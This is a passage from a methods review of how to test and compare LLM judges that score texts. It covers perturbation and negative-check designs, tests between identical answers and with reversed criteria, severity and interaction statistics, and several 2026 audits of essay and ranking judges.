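| Fall with a reversal | 6.1 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 3.4 | −0.74 |

Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, test for a fall by fitting a straight line through the results at every level and using a one-sided test to check whether its slope is below zero. They acknowledge that a significant negative slope is consistent with a steady fall but does not prove one. The three patterns in the table have similar slopes, although scores in the late fall barely change with moderate damage and scores in the third pattern rise at one of the steps.

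Their experiment measured the accuracy of labels, not quality scores. GPT-5 mini labelled the sentiment of reviews and financial news after the researchers added typos and removed words, with five repetitions at each level of corruption. Accuracy fell significantly on all four text datasets. On tables of numbers, the same test found a significant fall in only 49 of 138 classification tasks. The method could easily be used to test quality scores, but these results don't show how such scores would change, since a model can mislabel a garbled review without assessing its quality.

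Another option is to compute the rank correlation between the level of damage and the average drop in score. *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026) does this for a judge of images. The correlation would be 1 for the first two patterns and 0.8 for the third, so it detects the reversal but not the late fall. It is also a weak test when there are few levels, because with four, counting the undamaged version, a perfect order arises by chance one time in 24.

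To claim that scores fall steadily, a researcher should test each step separately and require every test to pass. For a claim about the overall trend, it makes sense to fit a slope for each story and test those slopes, so that repeated runs are not counted as extra stories.

### Degraded literature

In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) deliberately weakened much better writing, using passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell. Moëll made six degraded versions of each passage by hand. Five each weakened one feature, and the sixth weakened all of them. DeepSeek R1 scored every version out of 10 in five separate runs.

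| What the edit weakened | Average loss, in points |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.41 |
| Imagery | 0.56 |
| Rhythm | 1.99 |
| Voice | 2.34 |
| Sentence structure | 2.78 |
| All five | 5.64 |

The model's scores fell only slightly when vocabulary was degraded, even though its written reasoning often cited precise word choice as a strength. Scores from Qwen's QwQ model fell by almost the same amount, 0.40 points, but it scored the degraded passages in only one run.

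The averages hide large differences between authors. Rewriting Woolf in a neutral voice lowered the score by 5.7 points, while doing the same to Orwell lowered it by 0.4. Without Woolf, the average drop for voice would be about 1.5 points instead of 2.34.

The reported p-values are far too small. For the version with every feature weakened, Moëll reports 6.0 × 10⁻⁸, which is 2/2²⁵, the smallest two-sided value a Wilcoxon test can give for 25 score changes. Moëll therefore seems to have treated five runs on each of five passages as 25 independent texts. With five passages, the smallest possible two-sided value is 2/32, or about 0.06. The confidence intervals are too narrow for the same reason. The published interval for voice is 1.59 to 3.16, but an interval based on the average for each passage would be about −0.1 to 4.8, or wider. The study describes these five passages well but is weak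 evidence about literature in general.

The repeated runs did correct one mistake. In the first run, weakening every feature at once lowered the score by 0.10 points more than the separate losses added together, which suggested that the features reinforced one another. Over five runs the difference reversed, and the combined loss was 2.45 points smaller than the sum. Moëll attributes the first result to noise and the reversal to scores being unable to fall below the bottom of the scale. The explanation for the reversal seems right, because Fitzgerald's passage lost 5.4 points for rhythm and 6.2 for structure, and no text can lose the combined 11.6 points on a 10-point scale.

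In a related test, the model recognised Morrison, García Márquez and Woolf in its reasoning, so some of the 9s and 10s for the originals may reflect their reputation. Heavy rewriting makes a passage both worse and harder to recognise, so a lower score may reflect either change. Good but obscure texts would avoid this problem. The edits also made some unintended changes. In the published example from Morrison's *Beloved*, the version with simpler vocabulary turns "spiteful" into "mean" but also drops a clause about the children. Sham edits would help control for such changes.

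### When the score should stay the same

A judge that lowered its score after every edit would pass all of these tests. Each planted difference therefore needs a matching negative check, an edit that doesn't change quality and so shouldn't change the score. Common choices are layout changes, paraphrases, longer or shorter versions, and exact copies.

Whether an edit is neutral depends on the criterion being scored. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) gives a prompt instructing a model to make an answer about 50% longer by adding redundant phrasing and restating existing points, without adding new facts. The longer answer should get the same score for accuracy, but a judge of style would be right to score it lower.

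Padding is also hard to keep neutral. Chen and colleagues had a model pad scientific claims, and it used phrases such as "as is well known", which add an assertion that is not in the evidence. Most annotators thought that the strength of the claim had changed in 67% of the first batch of 46. Three rewrites of the prompt did not fix this, but a program that rejected a fixed list of phrases reduced the figure to 11%. The annotators still disagreed so much about added detail that Chen and colleagues dropped both length checks. Changes to formatting, tone and word order did not cause this problem.

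A negative check is meant to show that an edit does not change scores, so it needs an equivalence test. Large changes in individual scores can average out to nearly zero, so researchers should also compare the size of those changes with the changes between repeated scores of the unedited text.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) shows why that baseline matters. It used a free tool of the same name, from the research organisation RAND, to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The judges scored school essays from 1 to 6 in the PERSUADE benchmark and gave yes-or-no verdicts on the safety of AI replies in the HarmBench and FORTRESS benchmarks. The figures below are the share of scores or verdicts that matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges. The layout figures also average three separate tests.

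| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Changed layout | 42.5% | 55.6% | 78.3% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Reply rewritten to reverse the verdict | not tested | 63.3% | 50.0% |

The essay results do not support Dev and colleagues' conclusion that changes in formatting hurt the judges' performance more than changes in wording. The match rate was 42.5% after a change of layout and even lower for unchanged essays. This measure compares each score with an expected score, not with the judge's own score for the original, so a consistent judge that was always one point too harsh would fail every test. The HarmBench results fit the conclusion better, but on FORTRESS, paraphrasing hurt performance much more than changing the layout did.

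The samples are also small. Each essay test used ten essays, so if a judge matches on four, the 95% confidence interval for its match rate is 12% to 74%. Dev and colleagues call these results preliminary. The tool is more useful than the results because it lets a person accept, correct or reject each edited text before the judge sees it. For a benchmark of AI agents, reviewers changed 14 of the 16 records that a model had edited to contain violations.

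Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, report the baseline, the negative checks and the planted damage side by side. Their tool had three judges score conversations from 1 to 10, and allowed a one-point change after a neutral edit. These are the results when Qwen 3.8 Max wrote the edits:

| Judge | Changed on repeat | Changed after neutral edits | Damage detected |
|---|---|---|---|
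| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.3% | 6.0% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.3% | 11.7% | 65.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.5% | 2.8% | 47.4% |

Gemma looks best on the first two measures, but it missed more than half of the damage. It was also less steady on other tasks. When it chose between two answers to a search query, repeating the request changed 0.3% of its verdicts, but neutral edits changed 16.0%.

The detection rate also depends on which model damages the texts. Switching from Qwen to Kimi K3 changed detection rates by an average of 7.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points for the neutral edits. For DeepSeek's verdicts on maths answers, the detection rate rose from 48.6% to 67.6%. Detection rates from studies that use different damaged texts are therefore not comparable.

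### Choosing between identical answers

A judge that compares two answers can be tested with two identical ones, since the only correct verdict is a tie. Giving an exact copy to a judge that scores one text at a time only repeats the run. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls a preference between identical answers "dark current", after the current that a light sensor produces in the dark.

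The test used 102 tasks from the benchmark RewardBench 2. In one part, a judge compared the benchmark's preferred answer with an exact copy. In the other, it compared the preferred answer with a rejected one of similar length. Two models were each used with a neutral and a strict rubric, giving four judges. To pass the second part, a judge had to choose the preferred answer often enough for the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval to reach 75%. Ties counted as failures.

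| Judge | Preferences between copies | Chose the better answer | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 77.9% | Pass |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 53.9% | Miss |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% | Pass |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 74.5% | Miss |

All four judges were perfect on identical answers, but both judges using the strict rubric missed the threshold for choosing the better answer. Qwen3.6 missed by only half a percentage point, which hardly suggests that it is useless as a judge. Qwen2.5 missed by a lot, mainly because the strict rubric led it to declare more ties. Out of 204 comparisons, its ties rose from 1 to 67 and its wrong choices fell from 35 to 16. That could be a good trade when a wrong choice is much worse than a tie. Perfect results on identical answers establish little, since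 a judge that declared every pair a tie would also get them.

On the same tasks, gpt-oss-120b with the neutral rubric had the opposite result. It chose the better answer 89.2% of the time, well above the threshold, but preferred one of two identical answers in 2 of 102 cases. That rate is only 2%, but its upper bound is 6.0%, and the study required an upper bound of at most 5%. Usami and colleagues rightly say this does not show that the true rate is above 5%. Even with no such preferences in 102 cases, the upper bound would be 2.9%.

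Another test used 485 new tasks and a version of Qwen3.5. This judge never preferred a copy and passed the overall threshold with both rubrics. But with the strict rubric, it chose the preferred answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons (38%) on tasks that required following precise instructions. The overall pass would have misled anyone who planned to use the judge mainly for such tasks.

### Reversing the criterion

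Researchers can also keep the text fixed and change the rubric. If a judge really applies a criterion, reversing the criterion should reverse the judge's verdict.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge reverses its verdicts when its criteria are reversed. They used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with pass-or-fail criteria written by clinicians. A language model rewrote the criteria for 1,000 conversations to mean the opposite, and the researchers checked the rewritten criteria by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then assessed the same answers under both versions. It reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of the answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama.

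A judge that keeps its verdict when a criterion is reversed may still be following the rubric. Suppose the criterion "advises the patient to see a doctor" is changed to "advises the patient not to see a doctor". An answer that never mentions doctors fails both, so the judge is right to keep its verdict. The correct verdict is certain to change only if the new criterion is an exact negation, "does not advise the patient to see a doctor". The study does not report how many of its rewritten criteria were exact negations.

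The same judge also did poorly when the criterion stayed fixed and the answer changed. Given one answer written to satisfy the criterion and another written to violate it, the judge gave the expected pair of verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 cases. So its problem may be with the task in general, not only with the rubric. It is also a small model by current standards, and stronger judges might do much better. The test is inexpensive and easy to run on any judge, as long as a person checks that each reversed criterion calls for the opposite verdict.

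### Finding errors and recognising excellence

Planted damage is often cruder than the differences a judge has to assess in practice. Deleting 50 characters from a 340-character summary removes about one character in seven, whereas competent summaries differ in emphasis or in whether they overstate a finding. Chen and colleagues tested subtler edits like these. On average, the judges detected the removal of a hedge such as "may" only 21% of the time, and the stretching of a claim from some cases to all 45% of the time. Even the best of the seven judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the edits that mattered.

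A test that damages texts by increasing amounts is useful if its mildest damage is about as large as the quality differences that matter in use. For instance, a school that wants to separate neighbouring grades could set the mildest damage at a level that teachers think would lower a text's mark by one grade.

A harder problem is that damaging a text only tests whether a judge gives worse versions lower scores. A judge could give full marks to every competent story and still pass, because the damaged versions would score lower. Such a judge would be good at finding errors, but it couldn't choose a prize-winner because all the competent stories would tie.

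Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, had an LLM judge rate 200 short stories, half written by people and half by language models, from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions. The judge gave all 100 AI-written stories a 5 for creativity, originality, fluency, elaboration, effectiveness and value. Human readers gave those stories an average of 3.27 for creativity. Because the judge's scores for the AI-written stories don't vary on these six dimensions, they show no text effect. They still have plenty of room to fall if someone shuffles the paragraphs.

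Other judges may be too harsh at the top of the scale. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared LLM and human scores for Brazilian exam essays, marked from 0 to 1,000. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. The study describes these figures as upper limits, since some essays are in the top fifth partly because a human marker was generous, and any second marker would tend to score them lower. But if even part of the gap is real, these judges score good and excellent essays too close together, and a test that only damages texts would not reveal this.

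A planted improvement tests whether the judge's score rises when a story gets better. A skilled editor revises a good story, readers who do not know which version is which confirm that the revision is better, and the judge scores both. This takes much more work than deleting characters, because improving a good story requires skill and readers may disagree about whether the editor succeeded. It is easier to use existing pairs of drafts and finished versions, but the finished version is not always better, and a judge may recognise it if it has been published.

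## Testing for differences between judges

Judges A and B both separate the six stories reliably, but judge B gives lower scores and ranks the stories slightly differently. Severity shifts all of a judge's scores up or down, so a researcher can measure and correct for it. A text-by-judge interaction is a disagreement about particular texts that remains after that correction.

### Severity and interaction in the invented study

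These are the two judges' averages over three runs.

| Text | Judge A | Judge B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| T2 | 5.33 | 4.67 | 0.67 |
| T3 | 5.67 | 2.67 | 3.00 |
| T4 | 6.67 | 4.67 | 2.00 |
| T5 | 7.33 | 4.67 | 2.67 |
| T6 | 8.33 | 7.00 | 1.33 |
| Average | 6.11 | 4.33 | 1.78 |

If the judges differed only in severity, the gap would be about the same for every story. The average gap of 1.78 points estimates the difference in severity, and the departures from it estimate the interaction.

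Some departures would occur by chance, because the scores scatter. To test whether these six are too large to be due to chance, we square them and add them up, which gives 4.37. We then multiply by the number of runs (3) and divide by the number of judges (2) and the degrees of freedom (5), which gives an interaction mean square of 1.31. We measure the scatter as the average variance of a judge's repeated scores for one story, 0.306 over both judges, with 24 degrees of freedom. The F ratio is 1.31 / 0.306 = 4.29, and the p-value is 0.006. The judges therefore disagree about particular stories by more than scatter would usually cause.

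The judges disagree most clearly on T2 and T3. Judge A scores T3 0.33 points higher than T2, while judge B scores it 2 points lower. The difference between these gaps has a p-value of about 0.001. We picked this pair because it looked striking, so we should multiply the p-value by the 15 pairs we could have picked, which gives about 0.02. But judge A's gap is well within the scatter of its own scores, so the data are evidence that judge B rates T2 higher, but not that judge A rates T3 higher.

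An interaction can also arise when judges rank the stories in the same order. If one judge scores three stories 3, 6 and 9 and another scores them 5, 6 and 7, the gaps between stories differ only because the second judge uses less of the scale. Stretching its scores would remove the disagreement. The averages of judges A and B have nearly the same standard deviation (1.75 and 1.69), so a difference in spread does not explain the interaction here.

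With a pass mark of 6, judge A passes T4, T5 and T6, but judge B passes only T6. Adding 1.78 points to all of judge B's scores corrects for severity. Judge B then passes T4, T5 and T6, but also T2, which judge A fails.

### Choosing the comparison term

A test of whether judges differ in severity divides the mean square for judges, 28.4 here, by one of two other mean squares, which give very different results.

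| Comparison term | F ratio | Degrees of freedom | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run scatter, 0.306 | 93 | 1 and 24 | 1.40 to 2.16 |
| Text-by-judge interaction, 1.31 | 21.7 | 1 and 5 | 0.80 to 2.76 |

Dividing by the scatter tests whether judge B would still score these six stories lower if both judges scored them again. This is the right test when the stories are fixed cases. Dividing by the interaction tests whether judge B scores stories of this kind lower in general. A new set of six stories would have different gaps, some perhaps as small as T2's and others as large as T3's, and the interaction measures how much the gaps vary from story to story. With unlimited runs, the interval based on the scatter would shrink to a single point, but the interval based on the interaction would narrow only to about 0.9 to 2.6.

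Both tests give a significant result here, so the choice between them affects only how precise the result looks. In other studies, it could reverse the conclusion. Two judges could be equally severe in the long run but disagree about particular stories as much as A and B do. In a study of this size, the test against scatter would then find a significant difference in severity about a third of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

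Software usually divides by the scatter unless the researcher specifies that the texts are a sample. A simple way to avoid the mistake is to average each judge's runs and do a paired *t*-test on the six gaps. This gives *t* = 4.66 and a p-value of 0.006. The square of 4.66 is 21.7, so this is the same test.

### ICCs for consistency and for absolute agreement

Researchers can also summarise agreement between judges with an ICC. As with repeated runs, the consistency version ignores differences in severity and the absolute-agreement version counts them as error:

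```
consistency        = (MS_text − MS_int) / (MS_text + (k − 1) × MS_int)
absolute agreement = (MS_text − MS_int) / (MS_text + (k − 1) × MS_int + k × (MS_judge − MS_int) / n)
```

Here *MS* is a mean square, *int* is the interaction, *k* is the number of judges and *n* is the number of texts. With each judge's scores averaged over three runs, the mean squares are 5.46 for texts, 9.48 for judges and 0.437 for the interaction. These give a consistency of 0.85 and an absolute agreement of 0.56. A researcher who only wants to rank stories could reasonably use either judge, but nobody should mix their scores or apply the same pass mark to both.

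Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, calculated the consistency and absolute-agreement ICCs for LLM judges and human experts who rated replies to people seeking support. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings of how informative the replies were, both ICCs were 0.915. For GPT-4o's ratings of empathy, consistency was 0.835 but absolute agreement was only 0.288, because GPT-4o's ratings averaged 4.78 out of 5 and the experts' averaged 3.96.

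Those figures compare nine AI systems, each averaged over 1,000 conversations, so they do not show how well a judge ranks individual replies. They are also imprecise because there are only nine systems. The 95% interval for the 0.835 figure runs from 0.33 to 0.89.

### Ordinal regression and the Skewed Score framework

Analysis of variance treats the step from 5 to 6 as equal to the step from 9 to 10. Ordered logistic regression, a form of ordinal regression, does not assume this. In *Skewed Score* (2025), Dubois, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute made it the basis of a framework for testing LLM judges.

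The model gives each text a position φ on a hidden continuous scale. Boundaries called cutpoints divide that scale into the possible scores, and the model estimates them from the data, so they can be unevenly spaced. If *c* is the cutpoint just above score *s*, then

```
log-odds of a score of s or lower = c − φ
φ = baseline + grader effect + item effect + grader-by-item effect
```

The grader effect is severity with its sign reversed, and the grader-by-item effect is the interaction. If a story has a 38% chance of getting a 7 or higher from one judge, it has an 18% chance from a judge that is one unit more severe on the hidden scale. A 95% chance with the first judge would be 87% with the second. The same difference in severity therefore changes the chance less near the end of the scale, as is usual for scores on a limited scale.

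The method is Bayesian: it combines the data with prior assumptions to produce a probability distribution for each effect. An effect's 95% credible interval contains its true value with 95% probability if the model and the assumptions are right. With several human and LLM graders, a hierarchical model can treat each grader's effect as a draw from a distribution for its group. This makes the estimates for graders with few scores more stable and also compares the two groups' averages. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a plain-language summary, notes that the same approach can handle pass-or-fail verdicts and counts of mistakes.

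Dubois and colleagues also use the model to find out why graders disagree. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha is below zero, which looks like strong disagreement. They remove each grader's estimated severity, simulate new scores and recalculate alpha. It rises substantially, so most of the disagreement in that example came from differences in severity. All of their examples use simulated data, so the results demonstrate the method but are not evidence about real judges.

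The framework uses a region of practical equivalence, a Bayesian counterpart of the equivalence margin, to show that a difference is too small to matter. Dubois and colleagues mention a common choice of 0.1 standardised units either side of zero, or about 0.18 on the log-odds scale. A shift of 0.18 would raise a 50% chance of a high score to 54.5%. If the whole credible interval for the difference lies inside the region, the researcher can treat the graders as equivalent.

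Dubois and colleagues apply the region to the grader coefficient, which could mislead users. Their two-grader model codes the LLM as +1 and the human as −1, so the coefficient is half the difference between the graders. A coefficient of 0.18 therefore means a difference of 0.36, which would raise a 50% chance to 59%. Applying the region to the full difference would be better. Another weakness is that the conventional value, like the half-standard-deviation rule, is unrelated to any decision that depends on the scores.

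The basic model also assumes that all graders share the same cutpoints. A judge that bunches its scores in the middle breaks this assumption, and the bunching may then appear as an interaction. To support a claim about texts in general, the model should also draw the grader-by-item effects from a distribution whose spread it estimates, as the hierarchical version does for graders.

### A preregistered audit of 12 essay judges

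The most thorough test of severity in LLM judges so far is Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters*. Sunkavalli set the hypotheses and the rules for deciding them before collecting data. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen then scored essays from two public collections, three times each, at a temperature of 0.7. The first collection supplied 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and the second, ASAP, supplied 1,400 English essays. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable before scoring the English essays. The study cost about $460 in model fees.

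On the Portuguese essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below it, a difference of 219 points (95% interval 212 to 226). All the other judges also scored below the human average. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't change when a judge lowers every score by the same amount, so choosing a judge by its correlation with human scores can still mean choosing a severe one.

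The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, and nothing is known about the individual markers. This makes it uncertain how severe any judge is compared with a proper human standard. This uncertainty doesn't affect the 219-point difference between the two judges.

Two trained raters scored each of the English essays, so the LLM judges can be compared with people. The two raters' averages differed by 0.7 to 1.0% of the score range, depending on the essay set, while the most lenient and most severe LLM judges differed by 15 to 33%. This comparison exaggerates the contrast, because the extremes of 11 judges will usually be further apart than two people. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, and the judges' was still 8 to 15 times that of the human raters. A standard deviation based on two people is very rough, but that doesn't explain such a large difference.

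The crossed design also allowed Sunkavalli to divide up the variance of the Portuguese scores.

| Source | Share of variance | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 56.7% | 117 |
| Essay prompts | 3.5% | 29 |
| Judges (severity) | 16.7% | 64 |
| Judge by essay | 14.3% | 59 |
| Judge by prompt | 1.0% | 16 |
| Repeated runs | 7.8% | 43 |

The interaction is nearly as large as severity. After correcting for severity, two judges' long-run scores for the same essay would still typically differ by about 83 points (59 × √2).

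Part of the interaction may come from judges using less of the scale than people do, although the earlier figures for the Portuguese essays were only upper limits. Sunkavalli ran a fairer test on the English essays, sorting them by one human's scores and comparing the judges with the other human. On two of the four essay sets, all 11 judges were harsher on better essays. The third set had no such pattern, and on the fourth the typical judge was more lenient on better essays. Adding a constant to a judge's scores would therefore work better for some sets than for others.

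Severity also depends on the prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the judges kept nearly the same order of severity, with a rank correlation of 0.89. When the English rubric was reworded, the correlation was only 0.56, below the preregistered minimum of 0.8. Asking for one overall score on the Portuguese essays instead of five separate ones shifted severity by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. Severity therefore needs to be measured again whenever the model or the prompt changes.

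### Predictions that failed in the audit

Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity would change which judge agrees best with people. He estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, corrected its scores on the other half, and ranked the judges by agreement before and after the correction. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places. The largest swap was a change of 0.029 on the agreement scale, well below the 0.107 that chance could produce among 66 pairs. The study could not have detected swaps much smaller than 0.107, so it rules out only large ones.

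Another preregistered prediction concerned halo, the tendency to score a text similarly on every criterion because of a general impression. The planned comparison suggested that LLM judges had at least as much halo as people, but it compared judges on the Portuguese essays with people on the English ones. Sunkavalli then had the judges score two English sets on the same criteria as the human raters. On each set, one of the two human raters had at least as much halo as every judge. This second comparison is fairer, but Sunkavalli added it after seeing the first result and considers the question open. Scoring each criterion in a separate request reduced the typical halo correlation among six cheap judges from 0.31 to 0.16.

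Sunkavalli also expected "silent drift", in which a new version of a model changes its severity while its agreement with people stays the same. This prediction failed because agreement changed too.

### Version changes

The audit included five pairs of older and newer models. Four were successive versions within a family, and the Llama pair spanned a change of generation. A positive number in the table means the newer model gave higher scores.

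| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

To check these changes against chance, Sunkavalli repeatedly flipped the signs of the score changes at random and each time recorded the largest average change among all the pairs. All five real changes were larger than 99% of these maximums. Agreement with the human scores clearly changed in four of the pairs, and the result for Llama was inconclusive.

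Sonnet became more lenient and then much more severe, so the direction of one change did not predict the next. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would see its students' average fall by 133 points even if their writing had not changed. All the models ran on Amazon's hosting service, so the way it ran each model could partly explain the shifts.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive versions of the MiniMax model on several sets of judgments with known answers. Accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points from one version to the next, and none of the nine McNemar tests was significant. These tests compare the number of items that only the old version got right with the number that only the new version got right, so the result is not significant if a new version corrects 100 verdicts and spoils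 100 others. Accuracy in choosing the better of two answers also cannot reveal severity, because a severe judge marks down both. The small changes in accuracy therefore do not conflict with the previous study's results, and both studies fit Zhang and Yang's earlier finding that a new version replaced more than half of the top-scoring proposals.

### Recalibration and monitoring with anchor essays

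A researcher can correct for severity with anchor essays, a set that people have already scored. The judge scores the same essays, and the researcher adds the average difference between the human scores and the judge's to its later scores. Without correction, the judges in Sunkavalli's audit had a typical error of 191 points on new essays. Ten anchor essays reduced this to 167, 30 to 162 and 100 to 160.

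So most of the gain came from the first ten essays. The remaining error includes the judge's interaction with particular essays, its scatter and the errors in the human scores, none of which a constant correction removes. Linear equating, which also stretches or shrinks the judge's scale, reduced the typical error slightly further, to 154. A more flexible method that matched percentiles did worse than the constant correction, with a typical error of 178, because 100 essays were too few to estimate it well.

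The effect on pass-or-fail decisions was larger. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays had a passing human score but a failing score from Amazon's Nova Lite. After a correction based on 100 anchor essays, Nova Lite wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. That is a big improvement, but more than a quarter of its decisions still differed from the human ones. Sunkavalli concludes that no judge in the audit was good enough to make such decisions alone. That seems right, although some of the errors must be in the human scores.

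Researchers can also use anchor essays to monitor a judge. They keep the old version's scores for a fixed set of essays, have the new version score the same set and do a paired *t*-test on the changes. With 20 essays, this test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger version shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift in Opus required about 100 essays. The lowest standard deviation in the audit for changes to individual essays' scores was 47 points. With that standard deviation, the average change over 20 essays has a standard error of 10.5 points, so a 19-point shift is easy to miss. With 100 essays, the standard error is 4.7 points.

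Monitoring compares the judge only with its own past scores, so it doesn't require human scores. Those past scores must be stored in advance, because nobody can collect them after the provider withdraws the model, as happened to Claude Sonnet 4 during Sunkavalli's study.

### Conclusions that depend on the judge

Severity matters less when a judge only compares answers, but interaction can still change which system ranks higher. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested this with 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI replies. Five LLM judges compared the same pairs of replies, which came from nine AI systems, and saw each pair in both orders. Han and Kim then ranked the systems by the judges' results.

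Earlier work had suggested that LLM judges disagree with people about many individual replies but still rank systems in much the same order. Han and Kim therefore predicted in their preregistration that the median rank correlation with the human ranking would be above 0.8. The median was 0.667, with a 95% interval of 0.556 to 0.722.

| Judge | Rank correlation with human votes | System pairs in a different order, of 36 |
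|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.167 | 15 |

GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain its poor result. Excluding this model raises the median only to 0.778. The two cheaper models at the top agreed with voters more often than Opus and Sonnet did, but they aren't necessarily better judges of quality, because voters may reward a pleasant style more than correctness.

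With only nine systems, the rank correlations alone cannot show whether the disagreements were systematic, since random errors at each judge's error rate could have produced them. How the judges treated each provider's systems is better evidence. Relative to human voters, Opus, Sonnet and Gemini favoured their own provider's systems over other providers'. For example, people ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh, while Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both ranked it fourth. Haiku was an exception and marked Anthropic's systems down. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also found that judges favoured their own model family in all four families it tested. Bias for or against a judge's own family is a serious problem when researchers use the judge to compare that family with a competitor's.

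Repeating the comparison with a judge from another provider can expose a bad judge, but not a mistake that both judges share. The study compared 33 pairs of systems directly, and human votes showed a clear winner for 23. Haiku and Gemini each picked the human winner in 22 of these and got the same pair wrong, so checking one against the other didn't reveal the error. Luna reached a clear result for 14 pairs and was right about seven. When Haiku and Luna agreed, they were right about seven of eight pairs, but that left 15 pairs without a conclusion.

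Han and Kim dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results, though for practical reasons, and each comparison had only one human vote. Despite these weaknesses, the failed prediction is a good reason not to assume that rankings stay the same when the judge changes.

Whether a result is statistically significant can also depend on the judge. *Statistically Significant Results on Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results* examined whether medical chatbots recommended different treatments to patients of different genders and races. It found significant differences only with particular combinations of chatbot and judge, and it recommends using several judges.

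### The same text with seven judges

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) measured how far this dependence extends across criteria. Seven models from different companies scored 1,946 earnings calls, in which executives answer analysts' questions about their company's results. The models scored each call on 13 measures, such as sentiment, clarity and political risk. Most of these don't measure quality, but the procedure is the same as for a quality judge.

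The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment but only 0.32 for integrity, so two models that agree on one criterion may disagree on another. On average, differences between calls accounted for 34% of the variance, differences between the models' average scores for 33%, and the remainder for 32%. Each model scored each call only once, so the remainder includes both disagreements between models about particular calls and random variation in the scores. In Sunkavalli's audit, differences between texts accounted for about 60% of the variance, perhaps because the exam essays had an official rubric with five defined criteria.

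A precise definition does not always make judges agree. The lowest correlation, 0.23, was for a "specificity ratio", which required the models to count names, dates, amounts of money and similar details and divide by the number of words. The median count of these details ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's. The models also miscounted words, with totals ranging from a tenth of the true number to more than double. Using the true word count raised the correlation to 0.47, so it is better to do simple arithmetic in code than to leave it to the judge.

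In other cases, the models identified the same passage but applied the criterion differently. In one call, Best Buy's managers discussed import tariffs, and OpenAI's model gave the call 0.75 for political risk because of that discussion. Qwen's model also mentioned the tariffs but gave the call 0 because it did not count them as political risk. Such a disagreement suggests that the prompt needs to define the criterion better. The models' confidence did not help identify these cases, because pairs of models agreed slightly less when both were confident.

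These differences can change the conclusions of research. Boustanifar and Mansouri tested whether each measure was related to the company's share price after the call. For climate risk, the estimated relationship was negative with some models and positive with others, and it was significant with only one of the seven. Averaging the seven models' scores gave dependable rankings of the calls for ten of the 13 measures. The level of the average score was dependable for only five, because replacing some of the models would change it.

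Newer models agree more closely with each other, at least on the measures where older models disagreed most. Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 calls with models from September 2026. The correlation between OpenAI's and Google's models rose from 0.37 to 0.61 for the specificity ratio and from 0.68 to 0.73 for clarity. For sentiment, it rose only from 0.91 to 0.92.

### Whether personas count as separate judges

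Running one model with several personas is cheaper than using several models. A persona is an instruction to judge as a particular kind of reader, such as a strict critic or a supportive teacher. Each persona counts as a separate judge, as any different prompt would, so a researcher can test personas for severity and interaction. It is much less clear whether two personas provide independent opinions.

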